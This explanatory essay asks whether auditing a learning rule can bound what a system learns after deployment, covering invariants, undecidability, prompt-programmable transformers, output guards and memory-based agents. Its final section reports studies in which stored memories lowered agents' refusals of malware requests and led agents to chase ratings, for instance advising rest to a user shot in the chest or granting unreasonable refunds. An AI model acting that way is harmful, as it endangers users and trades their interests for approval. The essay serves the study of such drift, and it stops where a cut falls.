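# Can auditing a learning rule bound what it will learn after deployment?

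## What is fixed, what is learned, and what an audit can see

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, usually before release. Developers train a model, stop the training, test the result and ship it, so users get the same model that was tested. Some systems keep learning after release. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits as programmers type, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers retrain it on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with riders using an algorithm that updates itself from the results of its matches. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe both systems and argue that many more should work this way, because the world keeps changing after training ends.

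An inspector can study such a system's learning procedure before release, but what the system learns afterward will depend on events that have not happened yet. Can studying the procedure still establish limits on what the system will learn?

### A fixed rule and a changing state

Three symbols are enough to describe any of these systems. The learning rule U is the fixed procedure that turns experience into changed behaviour. The learned state s is whatever U changes as it runs, which may be the weights of a neural network, a file of stored notes, or the activations inside a network whose weights never move. A second fixed function, π, picks an action from the current state and the current input. Writing x(t) for the input at step t,

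s(t+1) = U(s(t), x(t)), action(t) = π(s(t), x(t)).

When s is fixed, π is an ordinary policy, a rule that assigns an action to each input. When s changes, the same π yields a different policy. An audit is any inspection, test or proof applied to the learning rule before deployment. The history is the whole sequence of inputs since deployment. Behdin and colleagues define a learning rule directly as a map from histories to policies (strictly, to probability distributions over policies). Running U from the first input to the last gives such a map.

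Alan Turing (1950) noticed something odd about this arrangement. If a machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, how can they change? He answered that the complete rules never change, and he compared them to the Constitution of the United States. The rules that change in learning are lesser ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a sense, then, the auditor of U holds a complete description of the machine. Turing also expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He saw no conflict between this ignorance and the existence of complete rules, and there is none, because a complete description of how a machine responds to every history is of limited use to someone who does not know which history it will have.

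Behdin and colleagues argue that forbidding learning after release, the obvious safeguard, also has risks, because hardware wears out, habits shift and regulations change until the frozen policy degrades or people have to step in. They recommend monitoring the learner as it runs and keeping a fallback policy ready. They also quote Lyft's engineers, who remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". The decline of frozen policies is a fair reason to want systems that learn after deployment, but it does not show that anyone can tell beforehand what those systems will do.

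### Networks that learn while their weights stay frozen

Two research groups showed in 2016 that a network can keep learning after its weights are frozen. Both worked with bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. A player faces several arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and must divide a limited number of pulls between finding the best arm and using it.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems of 100 pulls each. The network's activations carried over from each step to the next, and at every step it received its last action, the resulting reward and the trial number. The researchers then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new problems. It still came to favor the better arm. Over an episode, it lost less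 reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed algorithms, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, a method with a proof of optimality. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations. Without reward as an input, the network performed at chance.

In the notation above, the frozen weights contain both U and π, and the activations are s. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) makes the same division, with the weights encoding the algorithm and the activations storing that algorithm's state on the current problem. Over 1,000 bandit problems with ten arms and 100 pulls each, the network averaged 83.5 units of reward per problem, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces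 the development from such work to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learns unfamiliar tasks in a simulated world.

The bandit networks are old and tiny, but they illustrate the auditor's problem clearly. The weights are identical in an episode where the network settles on the left arm and in one where it settles on the right, so an auditor can't tell from the weights which arm it will choose. It would be more sensible to check whether the learning rule finds the better arm, and how reliably. Even that is harder than for UCB, because nobody wrote this rule down. When Wang and colleagues let the payout probabilities drift during an episode, the network behaved as though it raised its own learning rate in the more volatile episodes, which no one had programmed it to do. Its behavior also depended on the training problems. Networks trained on arms with linked payouts did worse when the arms were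 independent.

Large language models do something similar whenever a prompt contains examples of a task. This is usually called in-context learning, and it means that the input changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. Researchers disagree about whether it counts as learning. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that it meets the mathematical definition, then tests how well it works using 1.89 million predictions from each of four models on nine formal tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, peaking at 50 to 100, but was brittle when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples. This brittleness should not reassure an auditor, because a model that learns badly from its context still changes its behaviour, and its results on one kind of data are a poor guide to its results on another.

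### The argument against auditing the rule

The case that an audit of the learning rule cannot settle what the system will do runs as follows.

1. Before deployment an auditor can examine U and π, along with the starting state.
2. What the system does at a later time depends on s as well as on π.
3. The value of s at that time depends on the history.
4. Nobody can list the possible histories in advance. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, different texts of 1,000 tokens.
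5. So an examination of U and π leaves open what the system will do after deployment.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a post of 7 January 2026 from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presents the current form of the argument. An evaluator tests a model M and writes a report on it. If the weights update in use, the public then uses M′, M″ and so on, and the report describes a system that no longer exists. The post gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that, when tested, refuses to write malware. Some users object to refusals by saying, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, the assistant's threshold for refusing drifts over thousands of conversations, even with no attacker involved. Repeated testing during deployment creates another problem, because the assistant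 also learns from the tests.

This is a thought experiment, and the post places continual learning at scale in frontier models some way in the future. It limits its concern to weights and sets aside memory and document retrieval, arguing that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference matters for repair but not for prediction, because a stored note and an altered weight are both parts of s, and an auditor who works before deployment has seen neither.

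Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute because they do little more than put the two equations into words. The argument depends mainly on the inference from step 4 to step 5, which is sound for an audit that only examines outputs. Someone who tried a billion texts a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10^25 of them. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a construction that shows how badly such testing can mislead. The tests at stage t cover the inputs 0 to t, and the system at stage t answers correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all larger ones. It therefore passes every test at every stage, though it is always defective. An auditor who looked only at outputs would miss the defect, but one who read the program would find the switch from right answers to wrong ones.

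### The reply from induction

Programmers often write programs that must work on infinitely many inputs, and they deal with this by writing a specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour that must hold. A sorting program, for example, must work on every list. *Insertion Sort*, from the textbook series Software Foundations, specifies that the output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input, so that the program neither loses nor adds an element.

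Insertion sort builds its output by taking elements one at a time and inserting each into a list that is already in order. The proof that the output is in order needs two facts, that the empty list is in order and that inserting an element into an ordered list keeps it in order. It follows that the output is in order after any number of insertions, without anyone having to enumerate the possible inputs. In a recent example with a more intricate program, Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat (2026) used two proof systems to certify variants of a card-sorting method for all lists over any ordered set of elements (*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq*).

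So the number of histories does not by itself make an audit impossible. Step 5 does not follow from step 4, because a proof about an arbitrary update can cover infinitely many histories.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) applies the method to networks with a changing state. Its smallest example has a single memory unit. At each step the network adds the input to its memory, replaces a negative total with zero, and outputs the result. The claim is that if every input is a real number between −3 and 3, the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proof shows that before step t the memory holds at most 3(t−1). This is true at step 1, when the memory is empty. If it is true at step t, then adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 3t, which is the bound for the next step. The output therefore stays at or below 15 through step 5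 for all of the infinitely many possible input sequences. At step 6 the bound is 18, and six inputs of 3 in a row reach it, so one can compute that the guarantee ends after step 5.

Two definitions generalise the example. The reachable set contains every learned state that some permitted history can produce. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that no permitted update can break. Every reachable state satisfies the invariant, but some unreachable states may satisfy it too. If every state that satisfies the invariant is safe, the system is safe for all permitted histories. If some of those states are bad, the system may be unsafe, or the invariant may be too loose to prove it safe.

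The difficult part is finding an invariant that is tight enough. Jacoby and colleagues note that the problem is typically undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case, and they search only among formulas of a few prescribed shapes. Experts also get invariants wrong. TimSort, the default sorting program in Java, Android and Python, runs on billions of devices. When de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove it correct, they found a bug, and they report in *Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python* (2015) that its designers had made a mistake in the invariant. They repaired the program, but according to *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024), the published proof for the repaired version showed only that one kind of crash could not occur, and did not show that the program sorts.

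Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. They point out that verifying a learner must either account for future changes as new data arrives or continue while the system runs. Induction over updates can account for future changes, but it requires a property to check, which can be harder to state for a learner than for a sorting algorithm. They ask what the specification could be for a vehicle module that tells humans from other objects, and advise specifying the whole vehicle's behavior instead, for instance by the distance it must keep from any object.

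### What no proof can exclude

If a learner can acquire every policy in some class, given the right history, then no guarantee that covers all histories can exclude any policy in that class. If one of those policies violates the specification, some permitted history leads the learner to it, and the system violates the specification after that history.

A sorting program must turn every list into the one output its specification dictates, whereas people value a general learner because different histories lead it to different behaviour. An assistant that can pick up any team's way of working can pick up a bad one. In the extreme case, the class of behaviours a learner can acquire contains everything a computer can do. One example is a certain fixed transformer that a suitable prompt can turn into any program. An auditor may understand such a learner's rule perfectly and be able to prove that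 the guarantee is false. The remaining options are to shrink the class, restrict the histories, or settle for a claim about probable histories, which requires an assumption about where the data come from.

Gumbau Mezquita raises a broader objection. Rice's theorem (1953) states that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The preprint extends this to systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be an operation that turns each program into its successor, and call a program "preserving" if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Under mild conditions on Φ, being preserving is itself a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is preserving.

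The theorem is correct, but it bears on auditing less than it may seem to. It shows that no single algorithm can correctly judge every program, but an auditor has only one program to judge. Rice's theorem likewise implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, yet people prove particular sorting programs correct. The preprint also concludes that no algorithm can tell, for a program already known to be safe, whether its successor will be safe. That does not follow in general. In the preprint's illustration, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and Φ yields a program that answers on the input 0 at most. The successor is therefore never safe, so the answer is always no. (The conclusion does hold for some other choices of Φ, for example if the successor searches the old program's outputs for a zero and answers only once it has found one.) Gumbau Mezquita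 also concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. Most learning rules in use are restricted in some such way, because they adjust numbers by a formula that they cannot change.

### Three bounds on one valve

Designers who want a guarantee have tried to obtain it by building an invariant into the rule, by restricting the data, and by capping capacity, which is a measure of how many different behaviours a learner can acquire. A toy controller is enough to compare them. A valve opens when a learned number w exceeds 0.5. At the start w is 0, and after each sensor reading x the rule is

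w ← 0.9w + 0.1x.

So w is a running average in which recent readings count for more. The specification requires the valve to stay shut. If every reading is 1, w equals 1 − 0.9^t after t readings. That is 0.469 after six readings and 0.522 after seven, so the seventh reading opens the valve. If readings can take any value from −1 to 1, the reachable set is every number strictly between −1 and 1. Some of those states open the valve, so the audit rejects this controller without listing the histories.

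Suppose the rule clips w at 0.4, storing 0.4 whenever the formula gives more. Then w is at most 0.4 at the start and after every update, which makes this bound an invariant of the rule, and the valve stays shut. The proof assumes nothing about the readings, so it holds even if a broken sensor or a hostile person supplies x. But the valve will also stay shut in an emergency when it should open. The bound applies to the state, and we know that it limits behaviour only because we can read the threshold of 0.5. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several remedies, including drift bounds, which would keep a deployed model within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A drift bound of 0.4 would be enough for the valve, but for a network with billions of weights, somebody would first have to show how far the weights can move before the behaviour turns bad.

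Restricting the data leaves the rule unchanged but admits only readings between −0.4 and 0.4. If w is in that range, its next value is at most 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4 in absolute value, so w stays in the range and the valve again stays shut. This time the proof depends on the screen that keeps out other readings. If w is close to 0.4 and the screen lets through a single reading of 1.5, w rises to about 0.51 and the valve opens.

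A cap on capacity, by contrast, limits how many policies a learner can hold but does not necessarily exclude the forbidden one. Learning theorists measure capacity in bits of memory, or by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a learner can label in every possible way. They use these measures to bound how much worse a learner can perform on new data than on old data. Suppose the valve's controller stores w as one bit, rounding the result of each update to 0 or 1. It can then hold at most two policies, one that keeps the valve shut and one that opens it. One bit is the smallest capacity that allows any learning, yet the forbidden policy is still one of the two. Whether the controller can reach that policy again depends on the rule and the data. With this rounding, a single reading above 5 switches w to 1, and the valve then stays open until a reading falls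 below −4.

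## A fixed transformer that a prompt can turn into any program

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A transformer's main operation is attention, which lets each position collect information from earlier positions. To write an answer, the model adds each predicted token to the sequence and reads the result again. Its weights stay the same while it does this, so in the notation of U, s and π, the state is the text so far.

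Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a learner can, in theory, acquire everything a computer can do. They built a single network of finite size and showed that, for every function a computer program can calculate, some finite prompt makes the network calculate it. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, which can be arbitrarily long, so the prompt cannot be a list of answers. The network cannot have memorised the functions either, because there are infinitely many of them and it has finitely many weights.

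### How the prompt becomes a program

The proof starts from a very small programming language whose programs work on two endless tapes, A and B. Each tape has cells that hold 0 or 1 and a head that points to one cell. An instruction can move a head one cell left or right, write 0 or 1 in the cell under it, jump to another instruction if that cell holds a particular value, or halt. The language can express any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes at most on the order of t log t steps in this language.

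The prompt lists the program's instructions in order. Most instructions have their own token. Jumps need several tokens because a jump can cover any distance and the vocabulary must be finite. The prompt encodes the distance by repeating a plus or minus token. The full vocabulary has 23 tokens.

The network runs the program by writing a log of the run. At each step it emits one or more tokens that record what it has just done and, for a jump, whether the condition held. It has no other memory, so it must work out the state of the tapes from the log. For example, a head's position is the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. Qiu and colleagues show how attention can find, in a sequence of −1s, 0s and +1s, the earliest point at which the running total equals the final total. Look-ups of this kind let the network recover its place in the program and the contents of a cell. The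 input is given as a log of an imaginary program that wrote it onto tape A. When the real program halts, the network prints the answer between two marker tokens.

The program "write 1 on tape A; if the cell holds 1, go back to the start; otherwise halt" becomes a prompt of seven tokens, and the network responds by repeating the same four tokens forever. Changing one token in the prompt makes the first instruction write 0 instead, so the jump fails and the run ends almost at once.

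### What the auditor can decide

Suppose the specification forbids one particular answer, a string of bits w. Some prompt produces w, because a program that prints w is easy to write and every program has a prompt. The same is true of any other behaviour a program can have. An audit of this network over all prompts is therefore quick, and it shows that the guarantee is false.

A more practical question is whether a particular prompt, such as one a user has just submitted, will ever lead to w. No algorithm can answer this for every prompt. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it in every case.

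1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program that runs P on x, throws away the result, and then prints w.
3. Translate the new program into a prompt.
4. Given this prompt, the network answers w if P halts on x, and otherwise never answers.

Anyone who could predict from the prompt whether w will appear could therefore solve the halting problem. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives a similar short proof that no procedure can decide in general whether a program is unsafe. The method predates prompting, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes how researchers used it in 2018 to show that even the most probable output of recurrent networks with exact fractions as weights is uncomputable.

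Running the network on a bad prompt will eventually produce w. But if the network never halts on a harmless prompt, no run, however long, can show that w will never appear.

Rice's theorem usually matters little to an auditor judging only one program. Here the auditor has only one network, but that network can run every program, so the difficulty of judging programs in general becomes the difficulty of judging this network across its prompts. Particular prompts can still be easy to judge. For example, the seven-token loop clearly never prints w.

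Undecidability can make it impossible to guarantee beforehand what a model will output, but supervision during deployment can still work, because checking an output can be much easier than predicting it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce every finite string, and a guard, which is a program that passes or blocks each output. They prove that an error-free guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned strings, but not for a ban on code that would do harm when run. Any guard that blocks all such code must also block infinitely many harmless programs. A monitor that watches the code run can do better if it sees every action and can stop each one in time, because it only has to recognise a forbidden action when the program is about to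 take it. Amer and colleagues also point out that their theorems set no minimum on the average error rate, so an imperfect guard may still be accurate in ordinary use.

### Finite windows and finite precision

Qiu and colleagues prove the theorem for an idealised network that uses exact arithmetic and replaces the usual form of attention with hardmax, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. They also show that rounded numbers suffice, but the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the run's length. A real model stores each number in a fixed number of bits and has a fixed context window, the amount of text it can read at once.

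With both fixed, the question about a given prompt becomes decidable, at least for a system that always picks the most probable token and keeps only the last N tokens in its window. Such a system must eventually repeat a window, and from then on it loops. An auditor could run it until the first repeated window and check whether w had appeared. But that run could be too long to be practical, because even a vocabulary of 23 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow more than 10^1361 possible windows.

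A cleverer method might avoid checking every input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, transformers that read a text once and then accept or reject it. They asked whether an algorithm can tell, for any given encoder, if there is some text that it accepts. No algorithm can do this for every idealised encoder, even if precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Capping the length makes the problem decidable, but it is still at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Fixed-width arithmetic also makes the problem decidable, but they prove that it is then NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out any method that is fast on every encoder. These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

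### Replies to the objection that the weights are special

Qiu and colleagues chose their weights by hand so that the network would run tape programs. Developers train language models to predict text, which may produce weights nothing like the hand-chosen ones. A developer could reasonably argue that a proof about one peculiar network has no bearing on a commercial product.

Several papers from 2026 find universality in weights that nobody designed for it, although their definitions of a prompt differ. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, use a network with one attention layer and random weights. Their prompts are soft: vectors of real numbers that go straight into the network and need not correspond to any token. Attention computes a weighted average, as does the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical statistical method that predicts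 a function's value at a point by averaging known values and giving nearby ones more weight. Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations for prompt vectors that make the two averages nearly agree. With enough vectors, the network can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions on a bounded domain. The method works for random weights with probability one, so an auditor who inspects those weights learns almost nothing about which function the network will compute. But a person typing into a chat window cannot send such a prompt, and approximating a continuous function is much less than running an arbitrary program.

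Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, change the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a vector. The table is normally part of the weights, so changing it is neither text prompting nor soft prompting. With a suitable table, a random network can imitate every attention-only transformer that has the same number of layers and of attention heads (attention operations that run side by side). Here too, the construction works with probability one. In a network with H heads in each of L layers, the required width grows in proportion to H^L, which for 8 heads and 12 layers is about 69 billion. Liu and colleagues prove that any construction that reproduces the original's attention patterns needs exponential growth in width. The result therefore seems to pose little practical threat.

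The most direct reply, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), uses a trained model and ordinary tokens. The researchers had Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published, imitate a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first. One Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules is universal, so it can run any program. The researchers wrote each of its symbols as a pair of tokens, put all the rules into a system prompt, and used an automated search to improve the prompt. With the final prompt and randomness switched off, Llama 4 gave the right response to all 1,857 pairs.

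Those 1,857 checks cover every program. At each step the model sees only the system prompt and two symbols, so if it handles every pair correctly, every step of any run will be correct, by induction. The kind of argument an auditor could use to prove a program safe here proves that the system can run any program. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already done the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2,027 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues used an open model so that others could repeat the check. They also got untrained networks to follow the rules. This worked for all 30 random initialisations of each of three architectures once the networks were 64 units wide. They had to train a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols into a code suited to the random network, so these prompts were learned vectors, not words.

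The Llama result shows that the weights don't have to be built by hand. It is less alarming than it sounds, though, because a table with 1,857 rows could replace the model. The loop and the unlimited string are in the software around the model. The answers are also encoded, and anyone able to set all this up could run the same program on a laptop. Still, each step is an innocuous look-up, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably carry out every step, whatever the program as a whole computes.

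### Universality depends on the surrounding system

If the loop and the memory are outside the network, the network may be the wrong thing to audit. Cui, Wei and He make a similar argument in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, a position paper from May 2026. They describe a deployed system as three fixed parts: a transformer, a decoding rule that picks each token, and a context manager that decides which text the transformer sees at each step.

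By this standard, they argue, most proofs of universality, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, are not about a fixed system. Those proofs require a window that holds the entire run, and often precision that grows with it, so a longer computation requires a bigger model. The result is a family of transformers, one for each length, like a set of circuits each designed for one input size. The proofs do show how much window and precision a given computation requires, but any deployed model has a limited amount of both.

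Cui and colleagues then work out what a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision can compute under different context managers. The table gives their results and the earlier ones they build on. Its last two columns show whether one algorithm can answer the auditor's questions for all systems of each kind. These two columns follow from standard results about automata.

| What the context manager does | Computing power | Will a given prompt lead to w? | Will any prompt, of any length, lead to w? |
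|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary when the window is full | At most that of a machine with a fixed amount of memory | Decidable | Decidable |
| Adds one token to the end at each step and drops the first | That of a machine with memory in proportion to the prompt | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Adds one or two tokens at each step and drops the first | Universal | Undecidable | Undecidable |
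| Lets the model read and write external memory | Universal | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A system that only summarises is too weak, in theory, to check whether two long strings are identical. An auditor could in principle settle every question about it, although the number of states to examine grows exponentially with the size of the context window. If the context manager instead allows up to two new tokens per step, the system can become universal. A context manager that can run Python makes the system universal whatever transformer it uses, and agents that keep notes in external memory can also be universal.

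An audit therefore has to treat the context manager as part of the learning rule U. A company could turn a decidable question into an undecidable one by changing how its product handles long conversations, without changing any weights. Cui and colleagues add that universality concerns only what a system can compute under some encoding, not whether the model will learn a given behaviour or use it reliably.

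### Which algorithm does in-context learning use?

An auditor might set universality aside and ask what a trained model does with ordinary examples in its prompt. If in-context learning turned out to be a familiar algorithm, the auditor could use existing mathematical results about it. The main candidate is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a set of weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the examples. A transformer might do something similar in its activations while its own weights stay frozen.

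The evidence for this comes mostly from small transformers trained on linear regression, where the prompt lists pairs of numbers and the network has to predict the next value. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews the theories, such networks can imitate both gradient descent and ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analysed which weights are optimal for the task. In their simplified setting, the best single layer performs one step of gradient descent with rescaled directions, and extra layers can perform further steps. On a rival account, the examples mainly help a model identify which of its training tasks it faces.

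These networks had been trained to do regression from examples, whereas language models pick up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, therefore tested LLaMA-7B, a model trained on natural text. They compared showing the model examples in its prompt with training it on the same examples by gradient descent. The two procedures changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

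Even for regression, an auditor who tests a transformer only on its training range can identify the wrong algorithm. Naim and Asher (2025), in *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions*, trained more than 30 small transformers to predict the values of polynomials. When the coefficients and inputs came from the training range, −1 to 1, the networks did about as well as the best algorithms, but they failed outside it. For straight lines, the average squared error was 0.0 with coefficients between −1 and 1, 4.0 when the coefficients could be as large as 5, and 27.85 when they could be as large as 10. Least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, would have made no error in any of these cases, because the data contained no noise. The networks seemed to have a highest and a lowest value that they could predict. A little beyond those limits, their predictions stayed near the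 limit, and further out they became random. Naim and Asher conclude that the networks were using none of the algorithms that other researchers had proposed, including linear regression, ridge regression and Newton's method.

There is one exact description of what a context does, but it leaves the algorithm open. It comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into an ordinary neural network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. Let a be the attention output for the user's query alone, and a + δ the output when the context is there as well. Then, as long as a is not zero,

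W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

So removing the context and adding ΔW to the weights gives exactly the same result. The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the formula in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

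They also show that adding the context one token at a time gives a series of updates that can be written as gradient descent. As they acknowledge, this is true of any series of additions to a matrix if one chooses the loss function to suit. The formula holds for any weights, even random ones, so it can't be used to identify which algorithm a particular model has learned. Their experiments provide some separate evidence. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied updates pointed in much the same direction as real gradient descent on the same examples and reduced the error in a similar way.

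The low rank of ΔW does not restrict what the layer can receive for a given query, because for any nonzero a and any target vector, some rank-one matrix turns a into the target. How much a context can change the model depends on how large δ can be and what the rest of the network does with it.

An auditor also cannot simply convert a prompt into one fixed weight change and inspect that. ΔW depends on a, and therefore on the query, so the same context produces a different update for each token the model processes. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues found a single update that approximated a context across many queries. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), extends the formula to every position in the sequence and finds that the weight update still has rank one, but leaves models trained on language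 to future work.

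## Agents that change behaviour through stored memory

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act, for example by running code, answering email or issuing refunds. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how these notes change an agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed.

After each task, the agent receives feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating, and stores a record of the episode. The record may be the full transcript or a summary that the model writes. When a new task arrives, the software around the model retrieves records that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model responds to both the task and the records, so it may act differently than it would with an empty memory. In the notation used so far, the stored text is s, the procedure for writing and filing records is U, and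 π consists of the retrieval step and the frozen model. If the model writes its own summaries, its weights are also part of U.

An agent's memory can be as simple as a set of plain text files. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer with access to files, passwords and the command line, reads and edits such files directly. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a March 2026 version in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They contrast its memory with designs that search a store of past records, summarise old ones or gradually forget them.

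### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful changes in self-improving agents. The results below come only from its experiments on memory. In other experiments, agents retrained their weights, built new tools or rewrote their workflows.

The researchers began with SE-Agent, a coding agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent practised for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and distilled its attempts into written strategies. This memory raised the share of bugs fixed in a 50-problem test from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave the model the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, each of which asks for malicious code such as ransomware or spyware.

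With no memory, the model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) and fulfilled one, an attack success rate of 0.6%. With the bug-fixing strategies in its prompt, it refused 87 (54.4%) and fulfilled 33, an attack success rate of 20.6%. The other 40 answers counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

However, the two prompts differed in more than the memory. The first only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. The second also included three statements that the model could learn from earlier successes. We cannot tell how much of the drop came from the strategies themselves without a run that kept this encouragement but replaced the strategies with irrelevant notes.

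Another result suggests that the wording of a request affects refusals but may not fully explain why they fell. Qwen2.5-72B, a smaller model, refused 46.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests before it accumulated memories of programming exercises and 11.9% afterward, while its attack success rate rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. In a different agent framework, also without memory, the same model refused only 36.3%. So the framing of a request can shift the refusal rate by ten points, but the drops after memory accumulated were 34 and 45 points.

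Shao and colleagues also tried telling SE-Agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. The refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, the rate of successful attacks fell to 13.1%, and bug-fixing performance did not drop.

### Learning to please the rater

An agent that remembers its ratings might learn to seek high ratings against the user's interests. To test this, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent records of three past successes and three past failures. In the published examples, the memory also lists the average rating for each type of action, and the prompt defines success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100.

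In one medical case, reassurance had succeeded 99% of the time and advice to go to the emergency room only 1% of the time, because earlier patients had resented false alarms. When the user then wrote that they had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest, deep breathing and plenty of water, and justified this by the poor ratings for emergency advice. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance, reasoning that the low ratings probably came from people who had not been in danger. In a customer-service case, an agent gave a full refund to a user who had asked about the exchange policy.

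In one of three runs, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Seven models together acted unsafely in 191 of 280 cases. With an empty memory, none of them made an unsafe choice. This comparison is cleaner than the one with malware because only the memory changes in the printed examples. But the researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the test measures what models do with skewed records, not how often agents would collect them.

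Qwen2.5-72B played the agent at a simulated customer-service desk for 100 rounds, starting with no memory, and answered ten test questions after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it favoured refunds. Its good behaviour through round 50 was therefore a poor guide to the next ten rounds.

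The raters may have been unusually perverse, though. Under the instructions that Shao and colleagues print, the simulated rater gives a high score only if the agent lies about what a product can do. Few real customers want that, although real users could plausibly make the complaints about false alarms.

The advice to treat memories as reference material also helped here, but it only reduced unsafe choices in the rating experiments from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

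### Whether the harm grows with the memory

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *MemEvoBench* to measure this kind of drift in a standard way. Its 108 question-and-answer cases cover 36 types of risk in seven fields, including health, finance and privacy. In another 83 cases, the agent uses tools such as email or a web shop. Every case starts with a memory that mixes sound entries with misleading ones. The misleading entries are mostly accurate but leave out a caveat or generalise too far, like a note that coffee relieved someone's migraine. Such entries can build up through ordinary mistakes, or attackers can plant them.

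The agent faces three related tasks in turn, and the software adds each response to the memory before the next task. In a second set of runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers. GPT-5.2 grades the responses strictly, failing an answer even if its only fault is omitting a warning about the relevant risk.

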